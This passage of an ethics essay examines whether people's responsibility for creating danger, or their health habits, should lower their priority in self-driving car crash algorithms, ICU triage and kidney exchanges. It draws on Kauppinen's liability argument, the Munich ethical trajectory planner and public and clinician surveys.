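In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen gives the fullest argument for applying liability to traffic accidents. He imagines Tom, Dick and Harry racing each other home from a party. They jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck, too late for her to brake. She can hit all three or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Under a rule that minimises expected deaths, she should steer at Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the three men's recklessness created the danger and Sven did nothing to cause it.

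In a second case, three marathon runners take a wrong turn because of misleading signs. They reasonably believe the road is closed to traffic, and they jump over a barrier in front of a car. The driver can hit either them or a pedestrian called Ned. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer toward Ned, since all four are innocent and one death is better than three.

On his account, people are at least minimally responsible for a dangerous situation if they meet three conditions:

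- they were in a position to know that their action carried a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation;
- they could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others;
- they acted voluntarily.

The marathon runners fail the first condition. Tom, Dick and Harry would fail the second if they were running from a terrorist attack. Kauppinen adds two principles. The first is that people who meet all three conditions are liable to harm if someone can shift the risk to them. The second is that if someone can shift a risk from a non-liable person to a liable one, they should normally do so, ideally in proportion to how liable the second person is.

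Kauppinen's verdict on Ricky implies a large discount. If she should hit three reckless men to save one pedestrian, Sven, then each of their lives counts for less than a third of his. Kauppinen would put this in terms of rights rather than weights, and he allows exceptions, such as averting a catastrophe. But three deaths are a harsh outcome for a drunken race, and someone could accept that the runners are liable and still think the number of deaths matters more. The case for liability is much stronger when the choice is between one reckless person and one innocent person.

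Kauppinen supports his view by asking which principles people could reasonably reject. Everyone has some objection to a rule that directs danger at them. But Tom could have avoided the danger by walking home, whereas Sven would suffer for a choice that other people made. Kauppinen notes that this resembles the luck egalitarian argument, and he describes the runners' bad luck as option luck and Sven's as brute luck.

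His wording might even cover B, who, by competing with A for the kidney, arguably helped create a situation in which someone must go without one. But Sven was safe until the runners appeared, and Ricky would have to drive at him to save the runners. A, by contrast, was already dying, and a hospital that gives B the kidney fails to save A but doesn't attack A. People usually have a stronger right not to be killed than to receive a particular organ, so liability gives a much weaker reason to put B second than to spare Sven.

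### Whether the passenger should bear the risk

Kauppinen's most controversial conclusion concerns people who have done nothing careless. Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained. One day a freak fault sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. Kauppinen argues as follows:

1. Even a conscientious user of a self-driving car knows, or should know, that using it may put someone who isn't liable at risk of serious harm. If the user had reasonable alternatives, the user is at least minimally responsible for that situation.
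2. Anyone who is at least minimally responsible for such a situation is liable to some degree.
3. So the user is liable, though only to a low degree.
4. A sunbather in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
5. If a third party can direct an unavoidable risk at either a liable or a non-liable person, the third party must choose the liable one, unless other moral considerations intervene.
6. The programmer is, and should be, a third party in relation to both the user and the sunbather.
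7. So the programmer must ensure that the car by default directs the risk, or most of it, at the user.

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin would reject premise 1. They argue that a user whose car crashes did only what other users do, and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this shows only that Jerry isn't to blame. His own argument is about who should fairly bear the harm, and Jerry's choice to travel by car is part of the reason there is any harm to bear.

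This is a good reply, but premise 1 applies to fewer people than it seems to. A child in the back seat didn't choose the car. Someone who needs it to reach a dialysis clinic in a town with no buses may have had no reasonable alternative. Kauppinen's own conditions would excuse both, and the car is unlikely to have information about why its passengers are travelling.

Premise 5 makes even a low degree of liability decisive when the harm can't be divided. Kauppinen suggests that the car could instead choose at random, perhaps with a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. In the weighted lottery described earlier, this would give Jerry's ticket a quarter of the weight of Janey's. That seems too little for a man who did nothing wrong, given that the slightly careless patient in the earlier example had a weight of 0.9. But Kauppinen offers the odds only as an illustration,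 and a programmer could set them closer to even.

Others would reject premise 6 and let users choose how their cars behave. Kauppinen would let them choose to sacrifice themselves but not to guarantee their own survival at a stranger's expense. He thinks a human driver in Jerry's position might be permitted not to steer into the ravine, because morality doesn't always require people to give up their lives. A programmer isn't in danger, so they can't use this excuse. By contrast, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that passengers can expect some partiality from a car that acts on their behalf, as one consideration among several.

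Unlike the passenger's case, the runners' case requires working out what people were thinking. Kauppinen doubts that cars can tell reckless runners from lost ones, and suggests that human drivers might take over in crowded places. He accepts that this would probably mean more accidents. Innocent people would die in those too, so the proposal helps only if human drivers would often recognise who was liable and act on it in time. Ricky can do so only because the example gives her enough clues.

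### An algorithm that discounts the risks of rule-breakers

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich have put a simpler version of this idea into software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites Kauppinen and includes responsibility as one of five principles for choosing a car's path. The program generates many paths, estimates the risk each would create for everyone nearby, and selects the one that scores best. It then does the same for the next moment.

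Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause:

R = p × H

A neural network predicts where other road users will go, which gives p. H runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimated it from American crash data. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a person's speed. For person 1 in a collision with person 2, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two people and their vehicles:

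Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

If a 1,500 kg car collides with a cyclist who weighs 100 kg including the bicycle, at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The program uses a standard S-shaped curve to convert this change in speed into a value for H, adjusting for which part of the vehicle would be hit. It then takes the highest value of p × H at any moment as the path's risk for that person.

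The five principles work like this:

- **Overall risk**, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, is the average of everyone's risks.
- **Equality** is the average difference between pairs of risks.
- **Maximin** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that the programmer chooses.
- **Responsibility** subtracts part of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.
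- **Maximum acceptable risk** rules out any path above a set limit, unless every path exceeds it.

The first four form a sum. If b, e and m are the weights on the first three principles, the cost of a path's risks is:

Cost = b × (average risk) + e × (average difference) + m × (greatest harm)^γ − b × (r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ)

Here r is each person's share of responsibility, from 0 up to but not including 1. When an acceptable path exists, the program also counts comfort and progress towards the destination. Otherwise it counts only risk.

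Three things can raise someone's r. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The program maps the area that each road user could legally and physically reach, and treats someone as responsible for a collision outside their area. The second is driving a motor vehicle, which gives a person a small r however well they drive, because heavy, fast vehicles make the road more dangerous. The third is having had more opportunity to avoid the crash, like a driver who runs into the car in front.

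The last term in the 2022 formula contains a mistake. The average divides each person's risk by the number of people, n, but the responsibility term doesn't. With two people, the risk to a cyclist whose r is 0.6 has a combined weight of b × (0.5 − 0.6) in these two terms. That weight is negative, so the two terms together favor paths that endanger the cyclist more. With ten people, this happens for any r above 0.1. Geisslinger's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, corrects the mistake by replacing the last b with b/n.

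### What the term does to one manoeuvre

Suppose a cyclist rides through a red light into the path of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane, with a 50 percent chance of hitting the cyclist, or swerve, with a 40 percent chance of a crash that hurts only its passenger. Either crash would cause a harm of 0.6, so the maximin term is the same for both manoeuvres and we can leave it out. The probabilities and the harm value are invented, but the weights of 0.53 for overall risk and 0.12 for equality come from a survey in Geisslinger's dissertation.

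| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.30 | 0 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cost if nobody is responsible | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Cost if the cyclist's r is 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.092 |

The responsibility term makes the car brake in its lane instead of swerving, so the cyclist bears the risk. The decision changes when the cyclist's r reaches about 0.29, or about 0.37 if the passenger also has an r of 0.1 for travelling by car. In this example, an r of 0.5 reduces the cyclist's overall weight to about two-thirds rather than half, because the equality term ignores responsibility.

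The equality term can also make the car choose a path that endangers the cyclist more and helps nobody. If the cyclist's risk is lower than the passenger's, increasing it makes the two risks more equal. With these weights and an r above about 0.55, that gain in equality outweighs the discounted harm to the cyclist. Choosing that path is like throwing the kidney away so that A and B are equal. Geisslinger wanted to prevent the car from punishing people, but his correction guarantees this only for the overall-risk and responsibility terms.

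Nobody has established what r should be for running a red light. The survey covered only overall risk, equality and maximin, and most of its 247 usable responses came from young men. Geisslinger says the values of r need further work, and someone still has to supply what Olsaretti calls a principle of stakes.

### What the simulations tested

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger compared the algorithm with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and with a baseline that ignored risk. The table shows the total harm from all the crashes, with each crash scored on the 0-to-1 scale.

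| Version | Self-driving car | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish version, the ethical one cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half and increased harm to the car by about 6 percent. Adding a limit on acceptable risk reduced total harm further, to 12.00 at the best setting.

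But the simulations left out the responsibility term. The other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car, so it made no sense to hold them responsible for avoiding it. The results support the other principles but don't show whether discounting rule-breakers' risks makes roads safer or fairer. In 2023 the university, TUM, said it planned to test the software on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR.

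The term could also blame the wrong person. Geisslinger describes a car whose sensors detect one vehicle but not a second one beyond it. If the first vehicle swerves to avoid the second, the car may treat the first driver as responsible for a danger they were trying to escape. Geisslinger and colleagues also concede that the program can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. They think imperfect ethics is better than none. That is reasonable for the other principles, since a car has to distribute risk somehow, but less convincing for responsibility, because a car can set r to 0.

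Some later work has done so in effect. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a driving system with a cost function based on the Munich one but keep only overall risk, equality and maximin, which leaves out responsibility. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that planners usually calculate risk from the car's own perspective, and that minimising this risk can increase the risk from other road users' perspectives. Perspective matters for responsibility too, because a manoeuvre that looks reckless from the car may look sensible to the person making it.

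### The rider with the helmet

Ignoring conduct can also be unfair. In a well-known example, a self-driving car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises expected harm will hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. That rider is put in greater danger for having taken more care. If riders knew about the rule, some might stop wearing helmets.

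If a car must hit one of two riders, and the expected harm is 0.4 for the one with a helmet and 0.7 for the one without, minimizing expected harm means hitting the helmeted rider. A responsibility discount would reverse that choice if it gave the other rider's harm a weight below about 0.57. But riding without a helmet mainly endangers the rider, so liability for imposing risk on others doesn't justify this discount. Riding without one shifts danger to the other rider only because a programmer told the car to take helmets into account.

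A simpler solution is to leave helmets out of the calculation and treat the riders alike. The Munich harm model does roughly this, since it distinguishes protected from unprotected road users but doesn't include helmets. If the car then chose between the riders at random, the average expected harm would rise from 0.4 to 0.55, but nobody would be at a disadvantage for having been careful. So the helmet case is a good objection to using every available fact to minimise harm, but it does little to justify penalising people who take risks with their own safety.

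### Jaywalkers and official guidance

Many people do want cars to consider who broke the rules. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that began in 2016, collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Players tended to spare pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers, though less so in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions. Overall, this preference was weaker than the preference for saving more lives, so it gives limited support to Kauppinen's view that Ricky should hit three reckless men to save one pedestrian. Players also saw only that someone was crossing against the signal, not why, and similar tests of language models omit the reason too.

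A German government ethics commission took a stricter view of what cars may consider, and Evans and colleagues report that it forbids "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Running a red light isn't a personal feature of this kind, so the ban doesn't clearly rule out a responsibility term. The commission also said that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't, which is close to Kauppinen's conclusion about Jerry and Janey.

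The European guidance supports the responsibility term less than Geisslinger and colleagues suggest when they cite the European Commission's call for a "culture of responsibility". The phrase comes from the expert report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), where it concerns the obligations of people who design and use automated vehicles. That recommendation doesn't propose less protection for careless pedestrians. The report also says that cars should adapt to vulnerable road users rather than the reverse. Giving less weight to a pedestrian who misjudged a crossing would fit poorly with that advice.

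### Refusing a vaccine

When intensive-care beds ran short during the Covid-19 pandemic, some people argued that patients who had refused vaccination should have lower priority. Park and Davies group the arguments for this view under responsibility, reciprocity and justice. A patient who refused may be sicker as a result, may have endangered others, and didn't contribute to a shared effort. It helps to consider these three facts separately.

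The first fact can raise the patient's priority. Unvaccinated patients were more likely to become severely ill, so a hospital that treated the most urgent cases first would often put them ahead of vaccinated patients. As with the helmet, the careful person may get lower priority because their precaution worked. But the sicker patient does need treatment more urgently, and becoming sicker through one's own choice is imprudence, like B's drinking, which doesn't make anyone liable for harm to others.

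A patient who refused vaccination could be liable if they infected the person who now needs the same bed, but hospitals could rarely know whether they had. Vaccination made people less likely to pass on COVID-19, but this protection faded within months and was weaker against the Omicron variant. Suppose refusing the vaccine raised the chance of infecting someone who then needed intensive care by 2 percentage points. That might justify a modest fine for everyone who refused, but a hospital that assumed a particular patient had caused the other patient's illness would nearly always be wrong.

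A better version of this argument is that people who refused vaccines helped fill the hospitals. They could foresee the consequences more easily than B could, because the news was reporting the bed shortage as it happened. But they were still competing for treatment, as A and B were, rather than attacking someone who was otherwise safe. The argument would apply equally to a skier who broke a leg while the wards were full. Kauppinen's conditions would also excuse people who couldn't have the vaccine for medical reasons, and perhaps some who had good reason to distrust their doctors.

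The argument from reciprocity is that vaccinated people accepted a small burden that helped protect everyone, while people who refused without a good reason enjoyed the benefit without sharing the burden. That seems unfair even if they never infected anyone. But the tax evader mentioned earlier also benefits without contributing, and hardly anyone would give a tax evader lower priority for a kidney. A government could also ask people who refused vaccination to pay money instead of giving them lower priority.

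Several governments made unvaccinated people pay, or planned to. From December 2021, Singapore stopped paying the full Covid hospital bills of people who were unvaccinated by choice, though they could still use the ordinary subsidies and insurance. In January 2022, Greece introduced fines of €100 a month for unvaccinated people aged 60 and over, which it suspended that spring. Quebec's premier also announced a special health charge for unvaccinated adults that January, but dropped the plan within weeks, saying that it was dividing people. Singapore's policy charged only people unlucky enough to become ill and need care, while the Greek fines and the Quebec plan applied whether or not people became ill.

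In August 2021, a group of doctors in North Texas came closer to using vaccination in triage. Its memo suggested that hospitals could consider vaccination status when allocating intensive-care beds, because it affected patients' chances of survival. The group backed away from the idea once the memo became public. The memo's reasoning concerned prognosis rather than past choices, but a doctor who already knows how ill a patient is may learn little more about the prognosis from a vaccination record.

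Vaccination records would be easy to add to a triage algorithm, and they are usually more reliable than notes about drinking. They show whether and when someone was vaccinated, but not why a person refused the vaccine or whether that person infected anyone. An algorithm that lowered a patient's priority based on the record alone would treat a frightened patient, a defiant one and one who couldn't get time off work the same way.

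## What the public and clinicians think, and an algorithm built on it

Philosophers haven't agreed on how much B's drinking should count, so a hospital might ask the people it serves. Several research teams have asked the public and doctors versions of this question. One team also used the public's answers to set the weights in an algorithm that matches patients with kidneys.

### Two experiments on A and B

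The case of A and B comes from two experiments that Lok Chan and colleagues describe in the collection edited by Davies and colleagues. For the first, they recruited 200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and dropped 12 who failed an attention check. The remaining 188 read eight short cases. In each case, the hospital gave the only kidney to A because B drank heavily, abused drugs, smoked or ate unhealthily. Each habit came up twice, once with B stopping after the diagnosis and once with B carrying on.

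Participants rated B's responsibility for three things on a scale from 1 to 5. The table averages their ratings over the four habits.

| B's responsibility for | B carried on | B stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.47 | 4.38 |
| The kidney disease | 4.11 | 3.77 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.96 | 3.17 |

Stopping lowered people's ratings of B's responsibility for not getting the kidney by 0.79 points. In the drinking case, the share who held B responsible for this fell from 75 to 52 percent. When the researchers sorted the ratings into "responsible", "neutral" and "not responsible", they found no significant change in B's perceived responsibility for the habit or the disease. A second analysis, using the ratings themselves, found small drops in both. These drops are odd, because B had already drunk heavily and fallen ill before deciding to stop. Perhaps people who approved of B's decision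 judged B more kindly in general.

This experiment measured blame but not priority, since the participants never chose who got the kidney. It also didn't separate responsibility for past choices from future risk, because a patient who keeps drinking may damage a new kidney.

Chan and colleagues corrected both problems in the second experiment. They recruited 520 people and kept the 445 who passed every attention check. B had now stopped drinking, smoking or taking drugs, B's doctor thought a relapse unlikely, and A and B had the same prospects. The researchers told one group that B had known the habit could cause kidney failure, another that B hadn't known but could easily have found out, and a third that B hadn't known and had no easy way to find out. Participants could choose A, choose B or decide at random.

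| Average over the three habits | B knew | B could easily have known | B had no easy way to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to A | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| Gave it to B | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Decided at random | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| Rated B at fault for missing out (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 4.77 | 4.57 |

People judged B's fault by what B knew. They rated B significantly more at fault in the first group than in either of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. But their choice of patient depended on what B *could* have known, since only the third group chose A less often. Chan and colleagues suggest that people expect patients to find out about serious risks, as the law does when it punishes negligence. They add that a hospital can more easily establish whether information was available than whether a patient had it.

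The effect on B's chances is smaller than it looks. If one randomly picked participant made the decision, and tossed a coin if their answer was "at random", B would get the kidney about 18 percent of the time in the first group, 16 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third. More people in the third group chose "at random", but fewer gave B the kidney outright.

Sixty-two percent chose A even when B had no easy way to know the risk, although on most accounts of responsibility B would then not be responsible for the kidney failure. Some participants may have assumed B knew that heavy drinking is generally unhealthy, which the experiment didn't rule out. Others may not have believed the doctor's forecast about relapse.

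Participants' own beliefs about habits mattered about as much as what the researchers told them. For each extra point on a five-point scale of belief that people control such habits, participants rated B's fault 0.51 higher. Telling them that B had no easy way to know the risk, rather than that B knew, lowered the rating by 0.57. Participants who believed more strongly in control also thought it less unfair to count the habit. On average, participants neither agreed nor disagreed that counting it would be unfair, although most had just counted it.

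People may have chosen A first and then blamed B to justify the choice, so we can't conclude that blaming B made them choose A. Because A and B would benefit equally, the experiment shows only that most people would let a bad habit break a tie.

### How much weight people give to conduct

*Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022) compared responsibility with other reasons for choosing between patients. In June 2020, the researchers asked 525 UK residents what doctors should consider if there weren't enough ventilators for Covid patients. Only 6 percent mentioned whether patients were responsible for their infection. Later that year, the researchers gave 505 other people a list of 30 features to score from −3 (strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favour).

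| Feature | Counted it against the patient | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Past violent crime | 46% | −0.65 |
| Caught Covid through needless risks | 44% | −0.41 |
| Responsible for catching Covid | 39% | −0.33 |
| Low chance of survival | 51% | −0.21 |
| Past non-violent crime | 21% | −0.03 |

Far more people counted responsibility once researchers listed it as a factor, so the way researchers ask affects how much support they find. Even then, the average penalty for being responsible for the infection was slight, about a sixth the size of the +2.02 score for a patient who would die very soon without a ventilator. That fits the view that conduct should break ties but not outweigh urgent need, although the survey didn't make anyone choose between the two.

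Chan and colleagues point out that participants may have expected risk-takers to catch Covid again and so to benefit less from treatment. The effect of violent crime on participants' choices is harder to explain this way, because committing such a crime doesn't change how well a ventilator works. Vaccines weren't yet available at the time of the study, but *Bolstering the epistemic argument against desert-based medical resource allocation* cites a 2022 survey in which Danes supported lower hospital priority for people who had deliberately refused a vaccine.

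People can express a small discount more precisely when they can divide what they give out. In the online half of *Who Deserves Care?*, a study by Godager, Lysne and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, people split six coins between two others. One recipient was always healthy with a low-risk lifestyle. The other received 49.7 percent of the coins on average when they were also healthy and low-risk, 55.7 percent when they were in poor health, and 44.4 percent when they had a high-risk lifestyle. The last share is about 0.89 of the first, so on average people applied a mild discount. However, choices about coins may not carry over to kidneys, and the average may combine many equal splits with a few harsh ones.

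Economists have also studied financial risks that people choose to take. In *Just Luck* (2013), Cappelen, Konow and colleagues found that most participants favoured some redistribution after the results of gambles were known. Many treated a gap between a lucky and an unlucky gambler differently from a gap between a gambler and someone who had played safe. Someone who applied that view to health would compensate B for being unluckier than C, who drank just as much and stayed well, but not by giving A less.

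### Doctors and smokers

Doctors may not admit to favouring careful patients if they know that their profession forbids penalising patients for their conduct. To avoid this problem, Björk and colleagues described only one patient to each respondent in their 2015 Swedish trial. They posted questionnaires to random samples of doctors and the public, describing a 59-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer and a new, expensive treatment that would give her about ten more weeks. Half the questionnaires said she was a long-term smoker and half said she had never smoked, and no respondent knew there was another version.

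| Would offer the treatment | To the non-smoker | To the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer specialists | 81.8% | 64.9% |
| Lung specialists | 72.9% | 67.2% |
| General practitioners | 69.1% | 56.3% |
| All doctors | 73.9% | 61.1% |
| General public | 83.8% | 68.7% |

The gap was statistically significant for every group except the lung specialists, who treat many smokers. But it seems to have had different causes among doctors and the public. Members of the public who held the smoker responsible for her cancer would treat her 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for those who didn't. The second figure is almost the same as the non-smoker's, so blame could account for nearly all of the public's gap. Among doctors, holding her responsible made no difference to how often they would treat her.

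Björk and colleagues suggest that doctors may reject penalising responsibility and still do it in a particular case without noticing. Or the doctors may have disliked treating a smoker for some other reason, such as expecting her to tolerate the treatment badly. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that asking doctors whether they blame a patient is a poor way to learn whether they will treat her differently. Nearly half the public sample didn't reply, and the case involved a cost to the health service rather than a rival patient, so the gap might be larger or smaller for A and B.

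In the other half of their study, Godager and colleagues tested doctors in their own practices. Someone contacted each doctor on behalf of an aunt or uncle who had just moved to the area and wanted a physical examination. Doctors offered an appointment 46.2 percent of the time when the message mentioned no health concern. The rate rose to 52.6 percent when the relative was worried about their weight and fell to 42.5 percent when they were worried about their smoking.

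The researchers treat weight as a sign of poor health and smoking as a risky lifestyle, and conclude that doctors penalise risky behaviour. But many people also blame patients for their weight, and doctors made more offers to those patients. So the result could reflect something particular to smoking. A smoker who is worried about smoking may want to stop, and a doctor who turns that patient away loses a chance to help. The conference slides give no sample sizes, so it is hard to judge the precision of a gap of less than four percentage points.

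Traina and Feiring interviewed 15 Norwegian clinicians in obesity treatment, infectious disease or transplantation between May 2018 and February 2019, using short hypothetical cases to prompt discussion. All 15 thought people should look after their health, but most were reluctant to make responsibility a formal criterion for priority. They objected that patients can't always avoid unhealthy behaviour, that its effects are uncertain, and that penalties would be harsh, intrusive and unfair to disadvantaged people. One said that patients should take responsibility for their health but shouldn't "be punished if they do not manage to do it".

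Yet most could describe cases in which conduct had affected priority. One said that patients who return to heavy drinking and destroy a transplanted liver don't get another. Another said that patients learn at the first consultation that they must lose weight or stop smoking before the second. The clinicians mostly defended such rules as ways to avoid wasting treatment, and few appealed to what patients deserve. Avoiding waste is a reason based on prognosis, but prognosis doesn't require permanently refusing a second liver whatever the patient has done since. Fifteen volunteers can't show how common these views are. *Bolstering the epistemic argument* cites a survey in which a substantial minority of Norwegian doctors supported using lifestyle to set priorities.

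### Turning answers into weights

A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors don't match them. Suppose Maria's husband can't give her a kidney and Tom's sister can't give him one, but each donor is compatible with the other patient. The two pairs can then swap donors. When there are hundreds of pairs and a swap can involve three or more of them, finding the best combination takes a computer, so exchanges in several countries use algorithms.

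Often more than one combination produces the greatest possible number of transplants. Maria and her husband might be able to swap with either of two pairs but not both. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, proposed using public opinion to break such ties.

They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk which features of patients should or shouldn't affect priority. Fifty-three said some kind of health behaviour, such as diet or drug use, should count, and five named one that shouldn't. Age and general health also scored highly, so the researchers created eight imaginary patients who varied in age, drinking and history of skin cancer. Another 289 people then each chose who should get a kidney in all 28 possible pairs of these patients.

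The researchers turned these 8,092 answers into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If patient i has score pᵢ and patient j has score pⱼ, then:

Probability that a participant chooses i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
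| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For the two healthy 30-year-olds, the probability of choosing the light drinker is 1.000 / (1.000 + 0.103), or 91 percent. But about 60 percent of the time, participants would choose the young heavy drinker over the healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks, so for many of them youth outweighed drinking.

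The 0.103 score measures how many people prefer one patient, not how strongly, so it would be a serious mistake to read it as a responsibility discount. If 91 people in 100 thought drinking should only break ties, and the other nine chose the drinker, the model would still give the drinker about a tenth of the light drinker's score. A programmer who used these scores to choose between saving different numbers of patients could let nine heavy drinkers die to save one light drinker, which nobody in the survey endorsed.

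Freedman and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that first finds the greatest number of transplants possible, then picks the combination with the highest total score among those that achieve it. The heavy drinker therefore never loses a kidney if that would mean saving fewer people.

### What the simulations showed

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times each with their algorithm and a standard one that ignored the scores. Both found kidneys for about 62 percent of patients. The standard algorithm treated all eight patient types alike, while the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

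Almost all of the difference was among pairs that were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Other pairs usually had enough possible swaps. As with the tie-break described earlier, the effect of a mild-sounding rule depends on how often patients tie, and here the ties were concentrated among already disadvantaged patients.

Young, healthy heavy drinkers did better than under the standard algorithm because they ranked third of the eight patient types. They ranked below light drinkers of the same age and health, but their youth more than made up for this against older patients. To find out whether the algorithm penalised drinking, a hospital would therefore have to compare drinkers with otherwise similar patients, rather than check whether drinkers got fewer kidneys than before.

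Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1 that kept the same order, and the results hardly changed. This is reassuring, since the size of the original gaps has no clear moral meaning. In principle the gaps could still matter, for example if one combination saves the first and last types in the table and another saves the second and third. The first combination has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 against 0.339), but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced numbers (1.997 against 1.993). Such cases were evidently too rare in the simulations to make much difference.

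The scores also mix blame with expected benefit. Participants learned how much the patients used to drink but not how long each would live with a new kidney, so they may have assumed that heavy drinkers would drink again. The survey therefore fails the equal-prognosis test described earlier. Chan and colleagues' second experiment passes it. If we again split the random decisions evenly, a randomly chosen participant in that experiment would have had about an 82 percent chance of giving the kidney to A rather than to a heavy drinker who knew the risk. The difference from 91 percent might reflect fears about prognosis, but the two surveys differed in other ways too.

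### People who disagree

A single set of scores always ranks the young light drinker above the young heavy drinker, although some participants disagreed. In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same answers to estimate how preferences vary across the population. Each time a new patient-donor pair joins the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random from that range and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney.

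This works a little like a weighted lottery. The heavy drinker usually loses to an otherwise identical patient, but can win when the algorithm draws the weights of people who don't hold drinking against anyone. Freedman reports that matched patients ranked higher on average in the sampled preferences, and that the number of transplants didn't fall. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the new algorithm was designed to satisfy the same preferences that Freedman used to score it. The better argument for the method is that it gives minority views some influence. But a patient who loses because the computer drew a stricter set of weights might reasonably ask why chance should decide which moral view applies to them.

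### People who change their minds

Individuals also give inconsistent answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose between imaginary kidney patients in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. The patients differed in eight ways, including daily drinks before diagnosis, violent crimes and years of life gained. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The analysis covered the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

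When people saw the same comparison more than once, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. They were less consistent when the comparison involved more trade-offs and when they took more features into account. Some people gradually relied on fewer features, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Models that the researchers trained on a person's answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people, depending on the model.

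These figures provide little evidence about heavy drinking in particular, because the patients in the repeated comparisons never differed by more than one drink a day. And if people change their answers at random, the majority view may stay the same. Suppose 91 percent of people really favour the light drinker, but everyone gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. About 83 percent will then appear to favour the light drinker, and the heavy drinker's score will rise from 0.10 to about 0.21. The order stays the same, so an algorithm that only breaks ties would make much the same choices. But a system that used the scores as weights would penalise the heavy drinker considerably less because of these errors.

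Changes in people's answers that aren't random are harder to deal with. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow people's earlier answers, their later ones or some combination. Someone who starts by weighing eight features and ends up looking only at drinking and age may have worked out what they care about, or may be tired. A programmer should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices look the same in both. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons.

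### From majority opinion to a rule for machines

One argument for having public hospitals' software count drinking against B is that most people would favour A, and these hospitals should follow the moral views of the people who pay for them. Chan and colleagues deny that surveys can show what is right, but they defend a weaker version of this argument. They argue that taxpayers may have some right to limit what public hospitals do, and that a hospital whose rules conflict too much with local opinion may lose the trust it needs to treat people.

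The weaker version is plausible, but the evidence supports only a small part of what a programmer would need. In one American experiment, most people would use a past habit to break a tie. In the British survey, fewer than half counted responsibility for infection against a patient. Neither result supports lowering a patient's priority enough to outweigh a real difference in benefit, or shows that people would distrust a hospital that used a lottery instead.

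The public also judges patients on more than drinking. The British participants held patients' violent crimes against them more strongly than needless risks, and more than a quarter wanted past contributions to society to count in a patient's favour. *Bolstering the epistemic argument* contends that counting one kind of desert and ignoring the others would be unfair, and that hospitals can't reliably measure them all. A programmer who adopted the public's view of drinkers but not its view of criminals would need a reason other than public opinion for the difference.

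People's answers also depend partly on their beliefs about facts. In the second kidney experiment, people who thought drinkers had more control over their drinking blamed B more. If they overestimate this control, a system trained on their answers would repeat the mistake in its rankings. Participants in these surveys heard no arguments from either side and couldn't question an addiction specialist. Freedman and colleagues accept that the public would need expert advice, and they don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

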